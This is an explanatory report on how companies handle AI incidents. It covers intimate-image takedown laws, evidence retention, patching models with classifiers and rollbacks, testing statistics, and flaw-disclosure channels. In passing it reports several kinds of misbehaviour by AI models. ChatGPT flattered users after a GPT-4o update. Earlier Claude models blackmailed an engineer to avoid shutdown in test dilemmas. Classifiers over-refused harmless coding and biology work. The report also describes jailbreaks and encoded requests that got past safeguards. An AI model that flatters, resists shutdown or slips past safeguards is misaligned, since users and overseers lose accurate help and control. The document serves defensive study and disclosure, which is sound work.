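The US Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025, and the FTC has enforced its removal rules since 19 May 2026. A platform must remove an intimate image, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. People without an account can also make requests. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added a similar duty to the Online Safety Act on 29 June 2026. It applies to search engines and to sites where users share material with each other. Providers can refuse if they think the picture is not intimate or the report doesn't come from the person shown or their representative.

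Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service must decide on notices promptly and carefully, though the Act sets no deadline in hours. The service must also give its reasons to the user whose material it removes. It can lose its protection from liability if a notice makes clear that something is illegal and it does not act quickly.

| | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 48 hours after a valid request | As soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours of the report | Prompt action, with no fixed limit |
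| Who can start the process | The person shown or their representative | The person shown or their representative | Anyone |
| Copies the site must remove | Known identical ones | Those it identifies as the same or substantially the same | Those the notice identifies |
| Duty on the company that generated the image | Only if it is also a covered platform | Only if it also runs a sharing site or search engine | Only if it also hosts users' material |

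The 48-hour deadline starts when the site receives a removal request. If a woman discovers a picture of herself ten days after it goes up and requests its removal that day, the site can show it for a total of 12 days and still comply with the law.

The photo app's owner knows about all forty thousand pictures, but in the US and the UK it cannot start the 48-hour removal deadline unless it represents the people pictured. It can still ask sites to remove the pictures voluntarily. In the EU, it could send the notices itself. The UK may move closer to the EU rule, since ministers can now authorise "trusted flaggers" to report intimate images, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026).

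The laws also differ in what they count as an intimate image. The US Act covers nudity and sexual acts, so most of the bikini pictures users requested from Grok would not qualify. The British definition also includes people in underwear or see-through clothing, but a bikini picture may still be hard to classify.

### Enforcement and the company behind the tool

Before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including X, to remind them of their duties. The agency then warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn photos of clothed people into nudes, that they appeared to have no process for requesting removal. The FTC (2026) template for these warnings states that they are not a formal finding that anyone broke the law.

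The Act covers platforms that serve the public and either are mainly a forum for users' material or regularly publish, host or make available intimate images without consent. The warnings show that FTC staff think nudify sites can meet this definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers a general chatbot that shows a picture only to the user who requested it. A covered generator must remove what is on its own platform but has no duty to pursue copies elsewhere.

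According to Osborne Clarke, the UK's Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it does not generate pornography. A photo app that makes nudes is therefore covered, but generating pornography creates a duty to check users' ages, not to take pictures down. Ministers can now extend the Act's duties to AI services and must report on their progress by 31 December 2026. Winston Taylor does not expect new rules before 2027 (*Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act*, 2026).

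Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom's codes have recommended hash matching for certain services with a medium or high risk of intimate image abuse. Services that don't use it must show that they limit the spread by equally effective means. Under Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), services that do use it should use a database at least as good as StopNCII's. Ofcom opened an enforcement programme on 9 September and promised to consult by the end of the year on updating its codes to reflect the 48-hour rule.

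Other laws target the tools used to create fake intimate images. These laws may prevent new images, but they do not remove existing ones. Since 29 June, it has been a crime in England and Wales to make or supply a tool designed or adapted to create such images. The Minnesota law that xAI failed to block has a similar aim, but Masnick (2026) argues in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* that it is much too broad and violates free speech.

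None of these removal duties covers a copy on a user's phone. The Crime and Policing Act would let a court in England and Wales order people convicted of certain intimate image offences to delete such pictures, with up to five years in prison for ignoring the order. This power was not yet in force in August 2026 and will not apply to offences committed before it takes effect, so it cannot help the people Grok digitally undressed in January.

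### Removing material without losing the evidence

A company should usually hide a harmful picture from the public immediately and destroy it later. A woman who sues may need the picture to prove what happened, and a regulator may have ordered the company to keep its records, as the European Commission did with X. The photo app's owner could move the files to a store that only two or three people can open. It should also record each file's hash, the account, the request and the model version. But someone who broke into an archive of forty thousand nude pictures could use them for blackmail, so the company needs to set a date for deleting them.

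Child sexual abuse material requires different treatment because possessing it is a crime. In the UK this includes AI-generated images. A company can't keep a collection in case someone needs it, but if it deletes everything immediately, the police may have only a hash and an account name.

US law partly resolves the conflict between removing child sexual abuse material and preserving it as evidence. A company that reports such material to NCMEC's CyberTipline must keep it for a year in secure storage with limited access. Until 2024 the period was 90 days, which could run out before investigators asked for the files. The company should therefore block public access to the material, report it, store it securely, and destroy it only when the legal period ends.

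These rules do not protect an outside researcher who downloads the same images to document the problem, so groups such as CCDH have good reason to avoid viewing them. Even the company's own engineers may create new illegal images if they repeat users' requests to check whether a fault is still there. The UK government can now make regulations giving authorised testers a defence, but testers will not have that defence until it does.

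In the US, evidence can also become unusable in court. The constitutional limits on searches apply to the government, so prosecutors can generally use what a company finds by voluntarily scanning its own service. If the government made the company scan, a defendant can argue that the scan was a government search without a warrant. Riana Pfefferkorn warned in *The Trump FTC's War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (Techdirt, 2025) that an FTC settlement with a large content platform over its failure to block abuse material had put prosecutions at risk. Whether anyone goes free depends on whether courts accept that argument.

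### Datasets and models people have downloaded

LAION-5B, a dataset released in 2022 by the German non-profit LAION, contained links to almost six billion captioned images for training AI models. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 entries pointed to suspected child sexual abuse material. Thiel used hashes and automated classifiers to avoid handling the images, and child-protection specialists confirmed about a thousand of the matches.

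LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it published a new version without 2,236 of the links. People with the old dataset could use the new one to clean their copies, but LAION could not make them do so. Removing the links also did not change any model already trained on the images.

One such model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that anyone could download and run. Thiel had recommended that sites stop distributing models based on it that lacked added safeguards. The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in August 2024. By then people had downloaded it millions of times, and another account soon offered a copy on the same site.

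Publishers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can still withdraw the model from the main sites, release a safer version and recommend it to new users. If they required registration, they can write to everyone who downloaded the old version. They can also ask hosting sites to remove versions that others have altered to produce abuse images.

British law will give hosts a further reason to agree. The Crime and Policing Act creates an offence covering tools made or adapted to generate child abuse images. Its definition is wide enough to include a model file, but probably not a general-purpose model that some people misuse. A host that did not know what a user had uploaded is not liable if it removes the file promptly on finding out. This offence was also not yet in force in August 2026.

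Hosts can find exact copies of a model by their cryptographic hash, but people routinely compress models to run on cheaper computers, which changes the hash. A publisher cannot delete a copy from a private machine or force its owner to install an update, and the owner can often disable watermarking by deleting a few lines of code. The publisher also has no log of the pictures those copies produce, so it cannot list them or supply their hashes. The people shown in the pictures have to find them before they can ask for their removal.

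## Fixing the model and checking that the fix holds

The photo app's owner has switched off edits of people and begun removing the pictures. Before it turns the feature back on, it needs a filter that works in every language and some evidence that it does. The pharmacy's fix is easier, and close to an ordinary software patch, because the fault lies in one dosing table. An engineer can correct the unit, ask the chatbot about every medicine in the table and compare the answers with the right doses.

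Many AI faults can't be traced to one part of the system. Microsoft warns that training data, later adjustments, retrieved documents and the user's conversation can combine to produce harmful behaviour, and that an investigation may narrow down the causes without isolating one defect. The company responding to the incident then has to change the behaviour without fully understanding it.

| Repair | Typical time | What it stops | What it misses | Cost to harmless use |
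|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of words or patterns | Minutes | Requests like those already seen | The same request in other words | Blocks anything that contains a listed phrase |
| New instructions to the model | Minutes to hours | Some of the behaviour, in every conversation | Cases where the model ignores the instruction | The model may apply the instruction too widely |
| Classifier on requests or answers | Hours to days | Variants of known requests | Harm unlike its training examples | Blocks some requests close to the forbidden subject |
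| Rollback | About a day | Whatever the last update introduced | Faults that the older version shares | Users lose the update's improvements |
| Retraining the model | Weeks to months | Possibly the tendency itself | Situations far from the training data | The model may become too cautious |

### Word lists and new instructions

A blocklist is the quickest repair because it requires no training. Someone adds a phrase, and the software refuses every request that contains it. At the photo app, a user who asks in slang will still get a nude picture, and the app may refuse a shop that wants the dress removed from a mannequin.

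Changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, is almost as fast. The pharmacy could tell its chatbot never to state a child's dose. Models usually follow such instructions, but nothing forces them to, and a persistent user can sometimes persuade them not to. The chatbot might also apply the instruction too broadly and refuse to say whether a children's medicine should be kept in the fridge.

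### Training a filter on a few examples

A classifier takes longer to build but can recognise requests that nobody has listed. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly a classifier can adapt to new *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards. No known defence stops every jailbreak, and attackers had publicly broken one of the best within hours of its release. The researchers therefore proposed that companies also get good at repairing their defences after an attack.

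Researchers tested five repair methods, giving each method a few successful examples of each of six known attack techniques. An AI model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each technique to give the methods more examples to work from. The best method retrained a classifier that screens users' requests. Given one example of each technique, it cut the success rate of new attacks more than 240-fold, and that of versions the researchers had deliberately altered more than 15-fold.

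Automatically written text patterns, which resemble a blocklist, also cut the success of the original techniques more than 15-fold, but they lost more of their effect when the attack changed. All five methods made the models refuse more harmless requests. The retrained classifier caused the smallest increase, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this was partly because its training included harmless requests from the collection used in the test. The experiment also started with a known successful attack, whereas nobody at the photo app noticed one for a whole weekend.

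Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from people it had asked to attack its classifiers. It trained a new classifier on imitations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. Attacks succeeded 0.53 per cent of the time, down from 11 per cent, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and one or two hours to evaluate, but deploying it could take days. Anthropic expects to need weeks or months to respond to attacks that expose a fundamental weakness.

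Other researchers have also tried to automate the discovery of new attacks. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *AdaptiveGuard* that a widely used classifier caught 72 per cent of plainly worded harmful requests but only 12 per cent of the same requests in an encoded form. Their classifier detects inputs that differ statistically from its training data and learns from them. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two updates. In a later comparison, however, it never reacted to two kinds of misinformation that read like ordinary text, and it might also have missed the photo app's plainly worded requests.

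That comparison comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a repair system that the Shenzhen company Sangfor has used on its commercial filter since April 2026. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new problem and collecting at least 30 examples. AI models then take five hours to write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. Checking and selecting these takes three hours, and training takes six. The whole process takes 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs a second stage of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand.

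The new filter goes live only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new problem, on a measure that counts both missed harm and false alarms. It must also lose no more than five points on any earlier problem. Between April and June, the system solved 14 of the 15 problems Sangfor had to repair. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training text, because the AI models that write the examples are weak in such languages. The photo app's owner could face the same difficulty, since its filter has to work in every language its users write.

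Even a successful repair leaves some harm. Sangfor's filter went from catching 42.6 per cent of harmful requests that promote gambling to catching 98.9 per cent. If the photo app's new filter did equally well against another 40,000 requests for nude pictures, about 450 would still get through.

A repair can also damage older protections. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that training a classifier on a new threat can make it worse at detecting old ones, and proposes adding a separate classifier for each threat. Sangfor instead starts from the same base model each time and trains it on the examples from all its repairs so far. Its model scored 96.7 on the first problem right after that repair, and 96.2 after five more repairs.

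### When the repair blocks harmless requests

A filter that refuses everything would pass any test made up only of harmful requests, so the company also has to test harmless requests, especially those that resemble harmful ones. After Anthropic's quick repair, the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic thought that more harmless biology examples in the training data could probably correct this.

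The same trade-off appeared on a larger scale in June 2026. Amazon researchers had got Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new model, to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone on 12 June. It then trained a new classifier to block the reported technique and restored the model on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. A US government testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong.

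The new classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic says that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so by its own account the fix inconvenienced programmers to block something available from other models. It deliberately sets its classifiers to refuse some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Anthropic says this margin can block harmless work such as installing patches and responding to security incidents, so the model could refuse to help a team during an attack.

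Companies can reduce over-blocking, but doing so may take longer than the original repair. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions, including those about symptoms and lab results, and passed them to a less capable model. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In tests, the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company had tried a similar approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), retraining classifiers on harmless topics that a previous version had wrongly refused.

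*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer classifiers flag 0.05 per cent of real traffic, while an earlier version refused 0.38 per cent. At ten million requests a day, that is 5,000 interruptions instead of 38,000, and most of the people interrupted have presumably done nothing wrong.

Users can report a mistaken block only if they know about it. Anthropic initially hid some of Fable 5's restrictions on AI development work. According to Fortune (2026), it later apologised, made them visible, and warned that false alarms might increase as it adapted the classifiers to new threats.

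Some repairs reduce both the harmful requests a filter misses and the harmless ones it blocks. Sangfor's original filter caught 97.4 per cent of harmful requests written as role-play, but it also blocked 67 per cent of the harmless ones. The repaired version caught 97.7 per cent of the harmful requests and blocked 1.7 per cent of the harmless ones. The original filter had been blocking requests because they were role-play, and training on harmless examples corrected this.

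### The GPT-4o rollback, April 2025

When an update causes the harm, the company can restore the previous version. OpenAI did this after a GPT-4o update made ChatGPT flatter its users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains in detail how the company failed to catch the fault before release.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. In this kind of training, the model writes answers, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

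Automated tests before the release looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and they seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI went with the test results over the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

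The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured whether users liked the answers, and flattery makes people like an answer more. The automated tests did not measure flattery either, so only the expert testers were likely to catch it.

The release began on 24 April and reached all users the next day. ChatGPT was soon praising and reassuring people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. The software developer Simon Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make important decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good.

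By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed* reports that free users got the old model back first. The new model had therefore run without a fix for more than two days after its full release, and some people used it for about four. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

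In that first statement, OpenAI said only that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, had found the statement "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer account, which resembled the reports engineers write after an outage. But OpenAI did not say in either statement how often ChatGPT flattered people before the update, during it or after the rollback. Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, asked soon afterwards whether ChatGPT was fixed. There was reason to doubt that it was, because users had reported strange conversations in March, before this update existed.

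A rollback also works only if an earlier version was free of the problem. It would help the pharmacy, whose trouble began with an update, but not the photo app, whose filter has worked only in English since the feature launched.

OpenAI said that behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a release even when the A/B results looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to expert testers, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. Of these commitments, only blocking a release because of testers' impressions would have made the difference in April. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because the public doesn't see the releases that OpenAI holds back.

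### Retraining the model

After a rollback, the model lacks the improvements the update was meant to bring, so the company usually has to train another update. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. Retraining could remove a harmful tendency, whereas a filter only blocks its results. But the model may instead learn to behave well only in situations like those in its training.

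Some earlier Claude models behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic first trained a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. Its rate of bad behaviour in testing fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with almost three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 per cent.

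The repair appeared successful on the test, but this kind of training did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits that covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such a repair risky because it makes the remaining problem harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

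A very different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked better. The model improved as much on the original test with one twenty-eighth of the training data, and did better in the audits. The reasoning in the answers mattered most. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of bad behaviour rose to 19 per cent.

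These experiments were on one company's models and concerned a broad failure of judgement. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak. In either case, the people who build the fix should not see all the tests used to evaluate it. For example, if the photo app's engineers train their filter on requests in 30 languages, someone else should test it in a language that wasn't in the training data.

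### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a repaired model fails on a share *p* of requests. The chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small, *np* is about 3 and the limit is about 3/*n*. The same rule applies to a sample of outputs with no harmful ones.

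| Clean tests, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures still possible at ten million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 a day |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 every ten days |

To support a claim of one failure in a million, the company therefore needs three million clean tests, and even then the model could fail ten times a day. If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*. The engineers have to start counting again after each change, including a fix for that failure, because the earlier tests were of the old version.

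Running three million tests is feasible. At one second each, they would take 35 days on one machine or 50 minutes on a thousand. Judging the answers is harder. An AI judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers would leave people with about 30,000 false alarms to read. If it also missed half the harmful answers, the company would need six million tests to support the same claim. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, cautions that its 95 per cent intervals cover only sampling error. They leave out mistakes by the judge and differences between runs.

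The tests must also be independent of one another and resemble real use. Asking the same question a million times mostly tests how the model answers that question. The photo app's owner could have run three million tests in English without a failure and still learned nothing about requests in Turkish.

### Determined users and the watch period

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future requests will be like the tests, but people who want the harmful output keep changing their requests until one works. In a public challenge, Anthropic invited people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by classifiers. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four managed all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50.

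A low average failure rate can be misleading. In later tests by Cunningham and colleagues, one version of their system had five serious failures in 569,000 attempts, or about one in 114,000. None of these attacks got full answers to every question, but experts working outside the official testing programme then found some that did. Anyone who copies a published attack of this kind can succeed far more often than once in 114,000 attempts.

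In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on an improved version, no one found a method that worked in full on every question. If the hours were independent, the 3/*n* rule would still allow a rate as high as one discovery every 570 hours or so. At that rate, a thousand people trying for an hour each might find one or two. Real attackers learn from each other and bring new ideas, so even this estimate may be too optimistic.

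After a repair, a company needs a *watch period*, in which it monitors the system and stands ready to switch it off again. Passing one test is weaker evidence than it would be for the photo viewer, because an AI model that answers a question safely may later answer the same question harmfully. Microsoft therefore recommends sustained monitoring under varied conditions after each stage of a repair, and considers this more important for AI than for ordinary patches.

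For an accidental fault, the right length for the watch period depends on how often the relevant question comes up. The pharmacy's chatbot had about 4,000 conversations about children's doses in nine days. If a pharmacist checks all such conversations from the nine days after the repair and finds no wrong dose, the true rate could still be high enough to produce about three wrong doses in the next nine days. A clean watch period of any length could still be followed by about three failures in the next period of equal length, if use stays the same and the checks miss nothing.

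When people are trying to get round the fix, the watch period must be long enough for them to succeed. The fastest person to complete Anthropic's challenge needed about 33 hours, so a two-day watch might end before a skilled attacker working normal hours got through. The photo app's owner could allow edits of people again under a low system-wide limit, have staff check a sample in each language every day, and raise the limit over several weeks. After that, the owner can check less often but can't stop, because people will keep finding new ways round the filter.

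### One repair for every user

Despite these difficulties, a company that hosts its own model has an advantage over most software vendors. It can change the model for everyone at once, so there is no patch gap, the delay before users install a fix. OpenAI's new system prompt started to reduce the flattery on the night the company wrote it, and the full rollback took about a day.

Other companies can still delay a repair. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it restored its own services first, and customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. A repair also doesn't reach copies that people have downloaded, and an operator may have its own filters and instructions to update.

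The same reach makes a bad repair dangerous. OpenAI's faulty update reached every user within two days, and a badly trained filter could just as quickly stop millions of people from getting answers about their health. A company can reduce this risk by giving the new version to a small share of users first, but during an incident this leaves everyone else exposed to the harm. The photo app's owner avoids this problem by letting a small group try the new filter while edits of people stay turned off for everyone else. The pharmacy should correct its table for every parent at once and keep a copy of the last version that gave the right doses, in case the correction goes wrong.

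## How outsiders report flaws, and when the details become public

Someone outside the company could have found the photo app's broken filter before the weekend of the forty thousand pictures. Suppose that a week earlier a student in Izmir uploads a photo of herself, asks in Turkish for a nude version and gets one. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) notes that most testing of AI models covers only English, so the company's own testers could easily have missed this flaw. It has harmed nobody yet, and if the student's report reaches an engineer who believes it, the company may fix the filter in time to prevent the incident.

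### Where a report stalls

The student first needs somewhere to send the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for reporting channels at 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI, and found none at 96 (36 per cent). They searched the companies' websites, general search engines and bug bounty platforms, which pay people for reporting faults. They may have missed a few channels, but the student would miss those too. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted for FLARE-AI didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

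If the photo app's owner has a contact address for security reports, the engineer who reads the message may reply that nobody broke in and no data leaked, so there is no vulnerability. An engineer who does investigate may try the same request, get a refusal because the model's answers vary, and close the report. The owner may also rent its model from a developer that never hears about the problem.

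A company can respond to a report and still leave part of the flaw in place. Suppose a student reports that a model's safety filter ignores Turkish. An engineer extends the filter to Turkish, the student tries again and gets a refusal, and both think the flaw is fixed, but the filter still ignores Portuguese. The reporter's check of the fix is a useful safeguard in software disclosure, but here it confirms only that the company fixed the example she sent.

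In one successful case, Google researchers found an attack that made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data, told OpenAI privately, and published after the usual 90 days. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, present this as a model of cooperation. But the Google researchers worked for a large company and knew the conventions, and security teams already recognise leaked data as a problem. Other researchers told several companies that one hidden character could disrupt their commercial language software. Piao and colleagues report that these researchers got little response and that most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time. CCDH had no more success with its reports to OpenAI.

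### What companies agree to look at

Piao and colleagues collected policies or contact pages from the 168 companies that had a reporting channel. Only 48, or 18 per cent of the full sample, mentioned AI problems. The researchers counted 140 mentions of specific kinds of problem in those 48 and noted whether the company accepted reports about each.

| Kind of problem | Mentions | Accepted | Share accepted |
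|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a security goal, such as access to another customer's data | 32 | 29 | 91% |
| Prompt injection (instructions planted in the text a model reads) | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The 45 per cent figure represents 10 of the 22 mentions of harmful output, so it excludes policies that don't mention the subject and companies without a policy. Across all 264 companies, Piao and colleagues found that only 5 per cent accepted reports about content problems such as discrimination, toxicity and misinformation. If the photo app's owner is typical, the chance that the student's flaw is in scope is closer to 5 per cent than to 45 per cent.

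A company may fix flaws that its policy doesn't mention, as the company behind Cursor, a programming tool, has done with AI vulnerabilities. The policies also date from August 2025 or earlier, and companies were revising them quickly.

Of the companies that exclude AI problems, eight said reporters could not demonstrate enough impact, seven said the supposed attack was expected behaviour, and five, including Meta, said people could not reproduce the problem consistently. OpenAI argued that model problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google turned down jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and partly because a complete fix may not be feasible. It sent abuse problems to a separate channel, saying such risks are "often inherent to product features".

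These are fair reasons not to pay a bounty for each bad answer, since a company that paid for every invented fact would soon get more reports than it could read. But they don't justify giving people nowhere to send a report. Google's point about the user's own session also doesn't apply to the photo app, where the user is happy with the result and someone else is harmed.

Piao and colleagues examined 320 incidents involving companies in their sample, taken from the public AI Incident Database. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of companies have policies that accept reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on the press, which notices an offensive chatbot more readily than a quiet data theft, so the true share of such incidents may be lower.

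Piao and colleagues recommend separate channels for safety problems, monitoring of how people use the product, and data that outsiders can study. They don't conclude that bug bounties should cover content. Eight companies in the sample, including OpenAI and GitHub, already sent people with AI problems to another form or address, without offering a reward. Such a channel would be enough for the student, as long as someone reads the reports.

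### Measuring a model against its own description

A single bad answer may prove very little. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to let some spam through. A report of one missed email is almost useless, and even thousands of missed emails may only mean that the filter needs more training data. A report that describes an easy way round the filter is much more useful. But some outputs are so bad that a report of just one is useful.

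Their proposal, *coordinated flaw disclosure*, gives the reporter and the company a standard to measure the output against. The company publishes an extended *model card*, a document that states what the system is for (its intent) and which limitations the company doesn't plan to fix (its scope). Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside that intent and scope, a narrower definition than FLARE-AI's. In one of the proposal's sample statements, the company promises pictures that are "safe for work, safe for children, and free of demographic bias". If the photo app's card included this promise, the student's picture would clearly contradict it.

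The reporter submits the requests, the outputs and an argument that the outputs conflict with the card. The company first checks that the examples support the claim, then decides whether the problem is in scope. If the company rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the company's confidential data without sharing it with the reporter. Once the company or the panel accepts a report, the examples become part of the tests for future versions, and software reruns them periodically in case the flaw comes back.

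The panel matters most when the dispute is about numbers. Suppose a customer reports 20 wrong doses that the pharmacy's chatbot gave. The chatbot is badly broken if those came from 25 questions, but it fails only once in a thousand times if they came from 20,000. The report would look the same in both cases unless the customer stated how many questions were asked. The pharmacy could reject the report as a biased sample, and the panel could ask for the pharmacy's own records before accepting that objection.

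Because the company writes the card, the photo app's owner could list "requests in languages other than English" as a known limitation and reject the student's report under its own rules. Cattell and colleagues would bring any sufficiently common use into scope, whatever the card says, but somebody has to choose the threshold. A panel would also need funding and companies willing to accept decisions against them. In software disclosure, a rejected reporter can always publish, and the threat of publication may get a company to act faster than an appeal would.

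### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI takes its broad definition of a flaw from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper led by Longpre. Piao and colleagues say the paper calls for standardised reports, legal protection for researchers, and relays that pass reports along the supply chain. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the standard report and the relay.

A survey of 12 reporting systems shows why a reporter might give up: the forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems let people stay anonymous. Even long forms could omit details that engineers need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they want to know the model's version, whether the person reached it through a website, an API or another company's product, and where the person was, because laws differ. To identify the system, most forms had only a field for the model's name. Recipients also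 want to know whether the reporter has already gone public or is about to, but only the forms from CERT/CC and Google included that question.

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers to the first two determine which further questions appear, so someone reporting a misread dosing table wouldn't have to describe an attacker. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The software then suggests recipients and produces a file that other systems can process automatically. Reporters can download this file or have FLARE-AI send it to the developers, government agencies and incident databases they choose. The student could notify the photo app's owner and the model's developer at the same time.

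FLARE-AI directs anyone who answers yes to the third question to the appropriate authorities and takes the report no further. This protects reporters, because even submitting such a picture as evidence may be a crime. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance of this kind. The drawback is that a developer whose filter is failing may have to wait for the authorities to tell them.

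Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form on flaws they had previously found. These sessions exposed confusing terms and missing options, which the designers corrected. The sessions did not measure whether the form leads companies to fix flaws faster, and the form cannot make a company act. Sending a report to many recipients also creates more copies that an attacker could steal, although FLARE-AI removes the most obvious target by not storing reports centrally.

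### Legal protection for testers

To find a flaw, a tester may have to break a company's terms of use or risk a charge under computer crime law. A *safe harbour* is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Piao and colleagues found that 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, compared with 18 per cent of the others. About one in five of all the companies, including those with no reporting channel, offered one.

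The law itself offers less protection. In the US, a 2022 Justice Department policy restrains prosecutors from charging good-faith security researchers, but it doesn't bind courts or prevent private lawsuits, as *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, points out. In Britain, ministers have said they will pursue a statutory defence for security researchers, but they had published no text by May 2026. Both measures concern hacking laws, and a tester who types requests into a photo app may face other legal risks.

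A company's promise also binds only that company. The photo app's owner can agree not to sue the student, but the developer behind it could still close her account. If she had tested the app on a classmate's photo instead of her own, the classmate could sue her too. No company can excuse a tester who generates illegal images of children, so outsiders take the greatest legal risk when they look for the most serious failures of image models.

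### When several developers have the same flaw

A flaw found in one AI product may also exist in other apps that use the same model, or in competing models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when both models could plausibly share the weakness. The finder has to contact each company whose product may be affected. If she contacts only one, it may fix its own product and leave the others exposed.

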